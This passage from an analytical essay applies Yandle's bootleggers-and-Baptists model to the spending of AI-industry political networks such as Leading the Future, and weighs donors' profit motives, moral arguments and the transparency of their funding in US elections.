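The network's results looked better in November. NDTV Profit reports that 41 of the 48 candidates it backed won seats in Congress, with two races still undecided, but many had safe seats and little record on AI. In Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, a Republican lobbyist says that "beat China" had not resonated with voters. A super PAC closely linked to the network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a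 state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI rules.

Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million to political causes over the whole election cycle, mainly to Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress. Many other issues were at stake that year, so we cannot infer from the losses how voters judged AI policy.

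The network may still get some value from the winners it backed. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". That threshold makes it easier to block a federal safety law, but it also makes it harder to override state laws, which takes an act of Congress. Leading the Future is well placed to keep Congress from acting, but in the meantime California, New York and Illinois continue to regulate AI.

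### Where the model fits better, and where it fits worse

The profit motive is easier to establish for these campaigns than for safety laws. Showing that Anthropic gains from an audit requirement means estimating what audits cost its rivals and whether customers would switch, whereas a lab that avoids a state requirement saves the cost of complying. The payments are also larger and more direct. Andreessen and Horowitz personally gave $25 million in 2025 to a network meant to defeat candidates like Bores, while Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action could not go towards elections.

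However, the donors' gain would mostly not be a rent. Yandle's bootlegger makes money because a rule shuts down his competitors. Repealing a safety law leaves competitors open for business and lowers their costs too. A company that mainly wants to save money is lobbying in the ordinary way, and Yandle's model isn't needed to explain that.

The moral supporters are also harder to separate from the donors. Andreessen, Brockman and Perault's firm supplied much of the public argument along with the money. They may well believe it, and Andreessen called AI development a moral imperative in his manifesto. But Yandle's Baptists would have campaigned whether or not anyone profited. The independent candidates for the Baptist role are free-market institutes, defenders of open science and people worried about China. Perault is a fellow of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that argues for lighter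 regulation, so there are personal links here too, like those between Anthropic and the safety groups.

Many of the people Yandle would most easily recognise as Baptists opposed the deregulators. Woolf reports that Christian ministers wrote to the White House in May 2025 asking for caution. One signatory, Jeff Grenell, trains pastors and worried that AI was replacing critical thought. Opposition from child-safety campaigners and the 17 governors also deprived the moratorium's supporters of the moral argument.

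The other difference is that the deregulators act openly. Yandle's bootleggers stay out of sight and let the churches speak, whereas Brockman and Andreessen put their names to their donations and Perault explained his firm's finances on a podcast. McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel (2019), in *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking*, argue that interest groups caught seeking private gain risk a public backlash, and that moral arguments reduce the risk. Leading the Future's experience is consistent with this. Its named donors became an issue in the Bores race, and Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself in October and said he would not give again. The two biggest AI networks put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis reported by HR News.

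The openness has limits, since donors to Build American AI can remain anonymous. A voter who saw the advertisement for Gober would not have learned that an AI group was promoting a policy. The money was easy to trace, but the network hid its purpose by talking about China, patriotism and Palantir.
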